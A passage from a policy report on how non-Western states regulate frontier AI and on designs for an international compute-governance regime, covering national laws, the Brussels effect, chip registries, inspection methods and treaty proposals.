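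Neither Korea's act nor its decree adopts the European idea of a channel for reporting serious incidents. Korea's only such provision is in voluntary guidelines for financial companies. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes a draft notice that would add incident management for the most powerful systems, which may fill part of the gap.

### Japan: a voluntary code and a large customer

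Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 imposes no penalties, bans or mandates, according to AgentScout's *AI Regulation & Policy Tracker* (2026), so a foreign developer that ignores it breaks no rule. In this respect, Japan has borrowed almost nothing from the EU.

The Japanese government has more influence as a customer. Its June 2026 guideline on buying generative AI uses check sheets to set testing requirements. Officials must verify a system before release and again after a major update to the model, and suppliers must report incidents. A developer that refuses these conditions loses the contract but can still sell to everyone else in Japan. The conditions could still influence the model, because a company that wants the contract has to produce evidence about how the model behaves.

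Japan's most influential text is probably the voluntary code of conduct for developers produced by the Hiroshima process in October 2023. Japan began the process that year while it held the presidency of the G7, a group of rich democracies. The code applies to "the most advanced AI systems". Schwab and colleagues consider the process the first multilateral effort to define its scope by what systems can do. Earlier texts, such as UNESCO's, covered AI in general. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions in the survey have joined the process's wider group of "Friends".

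This gives Japan a stronger claim to influence than hosting a summit usually does, since governing models by their capabilities has become common. But the EU and the United States also took part in the G7 talks, and the EU was drafting its own rules for general-purpose models at the same time. The published code doesn't show which parts came from Japan, and developers can ignore it without legal penalty.

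### The strictest rules are in bills

Bills in Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria would impose some of the most demanding duties in the survey. All three would require companies that provide AI to assess its risks and have it evaluated, but for now developers face no consequences under these bills if they refuse.

Brazil's bill has been before Congress since May 2023. Unlike the other two, it would also require providers to report serious incidents, though a regulator would set the deadline. Brazil already has 18 binding provisions on general-purpose AI, but they deal with criminal conduct, elections and the courts. One resolution, for example, requires courts to report harmful incidents involving generative AI within 72 hours, but OpenAI has no comparable duty in Brazil when the same model fails in a hospital.

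Kenya's February 2026 bill would create an AI commissioner with enforcement powers. Both Kenya's bill and Nigeria's would have a regulator accredit independent auditors, an idea the two countries took from financial and standards regulation rather than AI law. This could be valuable because most countries in the survey let companies check themselves. Kenya has promised a channel for reporting incidents, but only in its national strategy. Nigeria's bill, part of a wider law on the digital economy, contains no prohibitions or reporting duty.

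The main EU practice to spread elsewhere is sorting AI systems by how risky their uses are. No jurisdiction in the survey has adopted the EU's separate class of "general-purpose AI models" by name. This matters because a rule on models applies to the developer, while a rule on high-risk uses applies most naturally to the hospital or bank that uses the model.

Chile shows that a bill modelled closely on the EU's act can fail. Academics, companies and civil society groups all opposed the government's bill at public hearings, and the administration that took office in March 2026 has not supported it.

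Schwab and colleagues note that states with smaller AI industries are drafting the toughest rules, but don't claim to explain why. A government with few AI companies of its own has less to lose from strict rules. It also has less to offer a foreign developer in return for compliance, which may be one reason these bills stay in committee.

### Does a strict market change the model everywhere?

Much of the hope for national laws rests on the "Brussels effect", the idea that EU rules spread because companies want EU customers. Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, warns that people use the term loosely for several things. A law can apply abroad by its own terms, as Korea's does, other legislatures can copy it, or companies can adopt its standards everywhere because that is easier.

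Few countries have copied the EU's AI Act so far. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* finds that Peru has followed the act, while Brazil and Canada drafted similar laws but did not finish them. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, thinks "experimentalist governance", in which governments try different approaches and learn from one another, describes the act's influence better than the Brussels effect does.

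Whether companies will adopt one standard everywhere is less clear. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) tentatively expected parts of the EU's rules to spread this way, especially through large American companies. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* predicted a more limited effect.

The sceptical argument, which Schwab and colleagues take from a writer named Christoph, depends on how cheaply a company can treat markets differently. To comply with the EU's privacy law, companies rebuilt the systems that store and process data, and then had little reason to keep weaker ones elsewhere. With AI, the expensive part is building the model, and once that is done a developer can ship the same model everywhere, giving European customers a full risk assessment and Kenyan customers only a short notice.

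Iradukunda of the ILINA Program makes the opposing argument. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to safety measures in the model itself. If a developer trains a model to refuse help with weapons, making a second version without that training for other countries costs money and has no obvious benefit. The strictest large market's rules would then become the baseline everywhere, at least for companies that have signed the code. Christoph accepts that frontier models may be an exception for this reason, if the EU specifies its requirements early enough.

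Both sides are probably right about different rules. A company can easily appoint an agent, file a report or label a product in one country only, but it would find it hard to limit safety training or protection against theft of a model's weights to one country. Most non-Western rules now in force are of the first kind.

Market size also affects whether a developer complies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule requires a change to a model. The developer can make the change everywhere at a cost of 12, build a separate version for 20, or leave the market and lose its profits there. It would make the change everywhere to keep an EU market worth 30, but would leave a Korean market worth 5. If three markets of Korea's size adopted the same rule, leaving them all would cost 15, so the developer would make the change.

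The three laws would have to match for this to work, and they currently don't. Only the EU and Korea decide which models a rule covers by measuring the model itself, and their thresholds differ by a factor of ten. Most of the others use written descriptions, often of what a system produces. A state that can't set the baseline alone may find it more useful to agree on a threshold with its neighbours than to write a stricter law. It could also benefit from whatever the EU achieves, without having any say in it.

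The EU itself has not yet provided a good test. Its powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began only in August 2026, according to *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수* (이 and 남, 2026). Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) expected the code to have a global impact, though it acknowledged heated debate about how much. Takshashila Institution's *Is Geopolitics Reversing the Brussels Effect* (2025) argued that the race for AI was already pulling the EU away from strict regulation. A clear example of a developer changing a model worldwide to satisfy a regulator would be much better evidence than these forecasts.

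### Should these states stop trying?

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks that states without frontier developers should stop trying to constrain American and Chinese ones. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, he accepts that entry rules for a vital market can in effect regulate how companies develop AI. But he doubts that these states can enforce a requirement that becomes a real burden, because a developer could ask the US administration to retaliate on its behalf.

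He also thinks that foreign regulation works best when officials negotiate it quietly and companies get used to it before politicians notice, and that AI now gets too much attention for that. In his view, a government that uses its limited leverage on rules for the world's benefit also has less left for its own citizens, who may lose jobs to AI while the profits and tax revenue go abroad.

Leicht wants these states to prepare for AI they can't control, for instance by defending themselves against misuse and finding ways to earn money in the AI economy. Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that such states can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. The Foundation for American Innovation's summary starts with the question of what contracts, technology and institutions could guarantee a steady supply of imported AI. It also covers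 how governments can support their citizens if income moves from workers to the owners of AI abroad.

South Korea's experience supports much of this. Most foreign developers had not registered an agent by August, and the government worried more about losing their products. A country with that worry will be careful about provoking the supplier. Ha Jung-woo, the new head of AI policy, warned in August that American export controls on top models could return at any time, as they had in June (Nam (2026), in *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*).

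Schwab and colleagues reply that these states have largely made Leicht's shift already, since most of their rules apply to the use of AI. The states still lack the power to act on test results. A government could let its safety institute order changes, or keep a failing model out of public services, without waiting for a treaty. This is a good answer for AI that a government buys or licenses, but a weaker one for a model that causes harm from another country or before release.

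Another reply is that the two goals support each other. Oladimeji argues that officials who understand how AI can fail will protect Nigerians better and have more to contribute in international negotiations. That seems right about expertise, but it doesn't answer Leicht's point about leverage, which a state can use up.

Forethought, a research organisation, agrees that access comes first but would use it differently. It wants these states to insist on the same commercial terms as American companies and keep as much economic and military power as they can. They would then use that power to ensure that AI far beyond human ability refuses to help the United States or China overpower them. Such a requirement would govern how developers build their models, which is the aim Leicht wants to drop. It would also require a way to check what the finished system would do, and none of the national laws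 provides one.

Leicht's position seems to be changing. In a podcast that Reed posted, he proposes that a group of allied democracies build frontier models together for about $500 billion over four years. That is $125 billion a year, more than two fifths of private AI investment in the United States in 2025. Members could regulate a developer on their own territory. Japan and South Korea might join, but Kenya and Nigeria almost certainly couldn't pay a meaningful share.

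States that can't build a model can still set conditions on what they buy. Leicht distinguishes between governments asking any supplier for evidence and governments favouring domestic companies, which he objects to as protectionism. Japan's guideline takes the first approach. Kenya or Brazil could ask for the same test results in their public contracts without waiting for their bills to pass, and a developer that has already prepared the results for Japan would have little reason to refuse.

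## Could a compute regime be built that rival political economies would join?

Rival powers could probably join the same compute regime if its rules were based on the number of chips and the amount of computing, regardless of who owned the machines. An inspector can count processors in a Chinese state data centre just as they can in a private American one. Agreeing on who controls the rules would be harder, because existing designs mostly leave that power with the states that make the chips or train the strongest models.

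### Three designs

#### A club of suppliers

O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, proposes a club built around the countries that supply advanced chips. The United States and its democratic allies would form the core, but most states willing to accept the terms could join. Members would commit themselves to:

- regulate frontier AI that anyone develops or deploys on their territory
- share the benefits of AI, especially with members in the Global South
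- keep dangerous AI capabilities from non-members, partly by restricting exports of chips and cloud computing.

The club's members would negotiate safety standards, which a central organisation would publish and each member would write into its own law. The organisation's experts would carry out inspections. Members would also review each other, as they do in the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. The club could expel a state that broke the rules, cutting it off from frontier hardware and software.

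Members without frontier developers could choose among cash, training, subsidised access to models, reserved capacity for running them and help adapting them to local needs. O'Keefe wants these members to be "in the driver's seat" when the club designs the benefits. He suggests that members may want a check on the "unilateral impulses" of the most powerful, but he doesn't set out an amendment procedure. Such a check would be hard to enforce, since a supplier can stop selling chips without amending any rules.

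#### An inspection agency

Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Members of a separate Secure Chips Agreement would enforce the agency's findings by refusing to export large quantities of the best chips to any state it had not found compliant with its safeguards. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts exports of nuclear material in much the same way.

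The main benefit for a state without frontier developers is that an international finding would determine whether it could buy chips, a decision an American official often makes now. But Belfield also proposes a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies to develop frontier AI, so equal access to chips would not mean an equal role in frontier development.

If the new agency copied the International Atomic Energy Agency's amendment rule, two thirds of its members would have to approve and then ratify any change to its statute. That would give states without chips real power over the statute, but not over the Secure Chips Agreement unless they had a vote there too.

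#### A limit on training

The most restrictive design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that expects AI far beyond human ability to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a full treaty, which would work as follows:

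1. Members ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a hundredth of the level at which South Korea's safety duties can begin. Between 50 and 100 existing models had already passed that level by mid-2025.
2. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations need approval and monitoring.
3. Within 120 days, members move every cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, into declared facilities and register the chips. They update the register at least every 90 days.
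4. Members also restrict research that could produce more powerful AI with less computing.

Enforcement would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to cyberattacks or military strikes on data centres. Members could keep using existing models. Chip sales between members would normally be approved and sales to non-members refused.

The United States and China would be the only initial members of the Executive Council, which could add others. The Council could amend the treaty by consensus. Other states could send recommendations, but the Council would be "not obligated to adopt" them. The two powers would also control ordinary research. An Indian university that wanted to train a model with 10<sup>23</sup> operations, for example, would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector.

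Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, would not be a party to the treaty, but Scher and colleagues suggest that it accept inspections anyway, as it already does for nuclear facilities. Leaving would be difficult, because a state would have to give 12 months' notice and then disable its large clusters or send them abroad. Scher and colleagues accept that governments lack the political will for such a treaty, and also propose a series of smaller steps towards it.

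### How members could check each other

A regime has to stop registered data centres from breaking the rules, track newly made chips, and find existing chips that nobody declared. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals and found that they pay most attention to registered data centres. Finding hidden data centres is likely to become impossible sooner than monitoring registered ones.

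*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 checks and controls by how close they are to use. The middle column below is based on those ratings, and the last column is inferred from how each method works.

| Method | Readiness | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Trade data is usable now, and a registry is close | How much computing a state has, and who owns it |
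| Location check | Close, if done in software | Roughly where the chips are |
| Site inspection | Usable now | The layout and equipment, and perhaps other secrets |
| Power monitoring | Usable now for coarse detection | The size of a site, but not what it is running |
| Detecting training from usage data | Usable now with cooperative operators | When large training runs take place |
| Evidence from a training run | Research | Possibly the model's weights, data and methods |
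| Meters and off-switches on chips | Research | How much computing the chips have done |

#### Counting and locating chips

Chip registries have a good starting point because few companies make frontier AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace many of the rest, but perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for. Knowing which company owns the chips also doesn't always show which building they are in.

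A location check could help with that. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A delayed reply can make the chip appear farther away than it is, but not closer. Using several servers can narrow down the area. According to a study that Ansari cites, a worldwide network would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years.

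#### Looking inside the building

On-site inspection needs no new technology. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest borrowing a nuclear practice in which inspectors compare a building with its plans during construction. This could show whether a data centre has hidden rooms for undeclared chips. Cameras could then show whether anyone moved or tampered with the declared chips.

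Proving what the chips did is much harder. Under one method, the developer would save the model's weights at intervals and record the data used in between. An inspector would choose an interval, repeat that part of the training and check whether it led to the next saved copy. An inspector who can do this has the model, so one proposal is to repeat the training on a neutral cluster that both sides trust. Researchers have not yet made these methods both secure and efficient.

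#### Finding hidden sites

Satellites can usually find a data centre of about 10,000 H100s, which draws some 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. One image classifier found all the sites above that size in its sample and none of the smaller ones. A hundred H100s fit into a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s might escape detection if a state concealed it.

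Stricter limits on training compute are easier to break in secret. Proposals that set a limit put it between 10<sup>24</sup> and 10<sup>27</sup> operations. At 40% of their top speed, 10,000 hidden H100s would pass 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about three days but would need almost ten months to pass 10<sup>26</sup>.

The problem gets worse as software improves. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years, a limit meant to prevent the same ability would have to be 27 times lower. Their draft therefore restricts research as well as chips. Developers are also learning to spread training across many sites, and start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections between continents. Baker and colleagues note that training on thousands of consumer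 devices, if it worked well, would defeat checks aimed at AI chips.

#### Who holds the keys?

Meters and off-switches inside chips could reduce the need for inspectors. In one design that Ansari describes, a chip drops to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. Such a chip would not have to be unbreakable, because a government laboratory could alter a few chips but hardly thousands, and inspectors would only need to find evidence of tampering. A secret flaw added at the factory would be more dangerous because it could affect every chip of that type. Importing states would have good reason to worry about such a flaw, since American companies design most of the chips.

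States will also ask who can switch the chips off. If only Washington could, the mechanism would make export controls permanent and nearly instant. Some researchers propose sharing the power by requiring a majority of a chosen group of governments to approve each licence. If India, Brazil and the UAE held three of five keys, they could stop the United States and China from shutting down anyone's chips. This would give them more direct power than any existing AI forum does. But nobody has built a prototype of shared control, and the superpowers would have to agree to it.

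There may not be much time to introduce mechanisms on chips. Ansari reports estimates that developing them would take 18 months to four years, and that the new chips would take another four years to become common. If work started now, the chips would become common between 2032 and 2034. In Ansari's pessimistic case, chipmaking will have spread to enough countries by about 2032 that the present suppliers could no longer impose such mechanisms.

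### Which rules depend on who owns the data centre?

A rule can apply to everyone in theory and still be much easier for some political economies to satisfy.

| What the rule asks | Private company | State-owned company |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips are there? | Inspectors count them | The same |
| How much computing did a run use? | Inspectors measure it | The same |
| Can inspectors enter? | The law may have to compel the owner | The government can order it, but may call the site military |
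| Where is the ultimate parent? | The company may be able to move | The company can hardly leave its own state |
| Is the country a "trusted partner"? | Depends on foreign policy | The same |
| Did an independent regulator approve? | Company and regulator are usually separate | One government may control both |
| Would staff report a violation? | They may risk their jobs | They may also risk prosecution for revealing state secrets |

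Counting chips, measuring computing and inspecting sites are close to neutral, and a regime built on them could include the United States, China and the Gulf states. Tests based on where a company is headquartered are not neutral, and neither is trusted-partner status, which depends more on political relationships than on conduct, as the top tier of the AI Diffusion Rule did. Trusted partners do not have to be democracies, however. According to Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026), Israel and Qatar joined the same American-led framework within 48 hours of each other in January 2026.

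Independent audits are the hardest case because they serve a real purpose. O'Keefe thinks the supplier club would work best if private companies did most frontier development and governments regulated them in good faith. If a ministry owns the developer, a fine only moves money within the government. International inspectors could solve part of this problem. They would also help in market economies, where governments may go easy on private companies they consider important to national security.

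To move privately owned chips into monitored facilities, the United States might have to take them from their owners and pay compensation. The draft treaty largely avoids this by letting large data centres stay in private hands under supervision. It also allows less intrusive inspection of sites that are sensitive for national security. That exception is sensible, but it would reward a state for putting its data centres under military control.

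Even neutral rules can have unequal effects. The draft treaty's ban on large training runs would apply equally to Kenya and the United States, but American and Chinese developers would keep the large models they had already trained, while Kenya could never train one. The Non-Proliferation Treaty creates a similar division. States without frontier models might still accept this if they feared the technology or got good access to existing models, but they would give up more than the neutral wording implies.

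### A sovereign wealth fund's data centre

Suppose a Gulf state's sovereign wealth fund owns a data centre with 20,000 H100s. It rents some of them to local companies and wants to train a national model on the rest.

In the supplier club, the government would pass a safety law that met the club's standards. Its regulator would then monitor the fund's largest customers. The fund could train its model if the model passed the required safety tests. But a minister might oversee both the fund and the regulator, so reviewers from other member states would have to judge whether the regulator would ever punish the fund. They might reasonably ask for international auditors.

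If the club expelled the state, the fund could keep the chips in its data centre but couldn't buy more. If the leading clusters kept growing at their recent rate, the fund's computing capacity relative to theirs would fall to about a sixth of its initial level within two years. That would be a serious penalty for a fund that wants to stay near the frontier, but it would matter less to one that mainly runs older models for local hospitals.

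Under the draft treaty, it would not matter whether the fund was independent. The fund would register its chips, and inspectors would monitor how it used them. It could run existing models, but training at 40% of the data centre's top speed would reach the level that needs approval in 21 minutes and the level that is banned in 35 hours, so the national model would probably be impossible.

The fund would therefore prefer the treaty if it mainly wanted to rent out computing power, and the club if it wanted to train models. Its government might judge differently, because it could help negotiate the standards in the club but would depend on a council of two foreign powers under the treaty. A compliance system like G42's would help with record-keeping in both cases but would not settle whether the regulator was independent.

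### Could a state in the middle act as a broker?

Tran argues that the great powers' mutual distrust gives some middle powers an opportunity. Even developers can't fully explain why a large model behaves as it does, and neither Washington nor Beijing can credibly verify the other's AI capabilities or commitments, so both have to rely on tests, audits and certificates. Tran compares this with medicine, where regulators use clinical trials to approve drugs they don't fully understand. A country with technical skill and close ties to both powers, which Tran calls a "technological swing state", could run these procedures and help both sides trust the results.

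Tran finds a different strategy in each of three countries:

- South Korea delays and hedges. It is an American ally, but more than half of its chip exports went to China in 2024, so both powers have a reason not to push it away. Tran sees the waivers for Korean factories in China as a result.
- Singapore works with different partners on different issues. Industry groups have used its Model AI Governance Framework, first published in 2019, as a template. Much of the region's data also passes through its cables and data centres.
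- India changes what other governments discuss. In Tran's account, its 2023 G20 summit moved attention from precaution and security to development and inclusion, and later negotiations kept some of that language.

These cases show that the three countries have useful connections, but not that any of them has certified anything between the United States and China. Annual licences have since replaced South Korea's waivers, Singapore is on the American licence list, and few governments needed India to persuade them of the case for development. Tran acknowledges that three cases are only a start, and does not claim to offer a full causal theory or assume that the states planned these strategies.

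Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would each receive all the information that the treaty's technical body collects and would verify compliance independently. This suggests another problem, because if they think their survival is at stake, they are unlikely to accept Singapore's certification in place of their own checks.

There may still be smaller jobs for a broker. India or Singapore could offer to host the neutral cluster for repeating training runs. Under the draft treaty, both the inspected state and the state that requested a surprise inspection would have to approve the inspectors, so experts from a third country would be natural candidates. The host would need to let both powers examine the hardware, especially if one of them had supplied it. It would also need people who could recognise a false training record, a rarer skill than writing ethical guidelines.

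### How wide should membership be?

A regime with a hundred members might end up with the weakest safety rules that all of them would accept. To avoid this, O'Keefe would limit the common standards to catastrophic risks and leave everything else to national governments. Scher and colleagues would let almost any state join but give very few the power to amend. This would stop the other members from weakening the rules, but the United States and China could still do so together. A compromise could borrow from the ozone fund by requiring a majority both among states with large data centres and among those without, so that neither group could change the rules alone.

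Wider membership could also put chips in more places where smugglers can get them. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) recommended that the United States keep developing data centres with the UAE and Saudi Arabia, with safeguards to stop them from overtaking it in AI computing. But such safeguards limit lawful growth as well as smuggling. A Gulf state that followed every security rule could still be stopped from expanding, which would be hard to reconcile with a goal of treating members equally.

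Narrow controls haven't prevented diversion either, since smugglers have already brought many chips into China. A member that registers its chips and admits inspectors should be a smaller risk than an outside buyer that does neither. The harder problem is a member that collects its benefits and then leaves. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) consider it difficult to protect such agreements against a country that later decides to break them.

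O'Keefe therefore warns against sharing chips and model weights in ways that would let a state leave the regime and keep them. Remote access to models is safer for the supplier, but the supplier can cut it off, as Anthropic's foreign users found in June 2026. Chips modified to run models well but train them badly might suit both sides. A hospital could keep using them during a dispute, and they would be of little use for training a rival frontier model. Engineers would still have to show that users could not reverse the changes.

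Another objection is that a broad regime could strengthen repressive governments. They could use the chips for surveillance, and Ansari cites a warning that they might also misuse chip registries. The draft treaty goes further and lets officials interview AI researchers and track where they work. Scher and colleagues reply that unrestricted development is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. That is an argument for limiting development, not for giving repressive governments more chips. Their treaty would also leave these governments free to use existing models for surveillance.

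If a regime required members to respect human rights before they received chips, it would no longer be indifferent to the type of government, and some of the states it most needed to inspect would stay out. It may be better to let every state join the registry and accept inspections, while each member decides whom to give subsidised computing. Repressive states would get less from joining, so they would need another reason to accept inspectors, such as assurance about what their rivals were doing.

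Keeping the regime small is risky because it gives excluded states more reason to build a rival supply chain. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model in which overly strict controls speed up the rival's innovation, while overly loose ones are easy to evade. O'Keefe accepts that an independent Chinese chip industry would seriously weaken the club unless it admitted China. For now, the suppliers can offer China something valuable in return for accepting inspections, but that offer will lose value as China becomes able to make more of its own chips.
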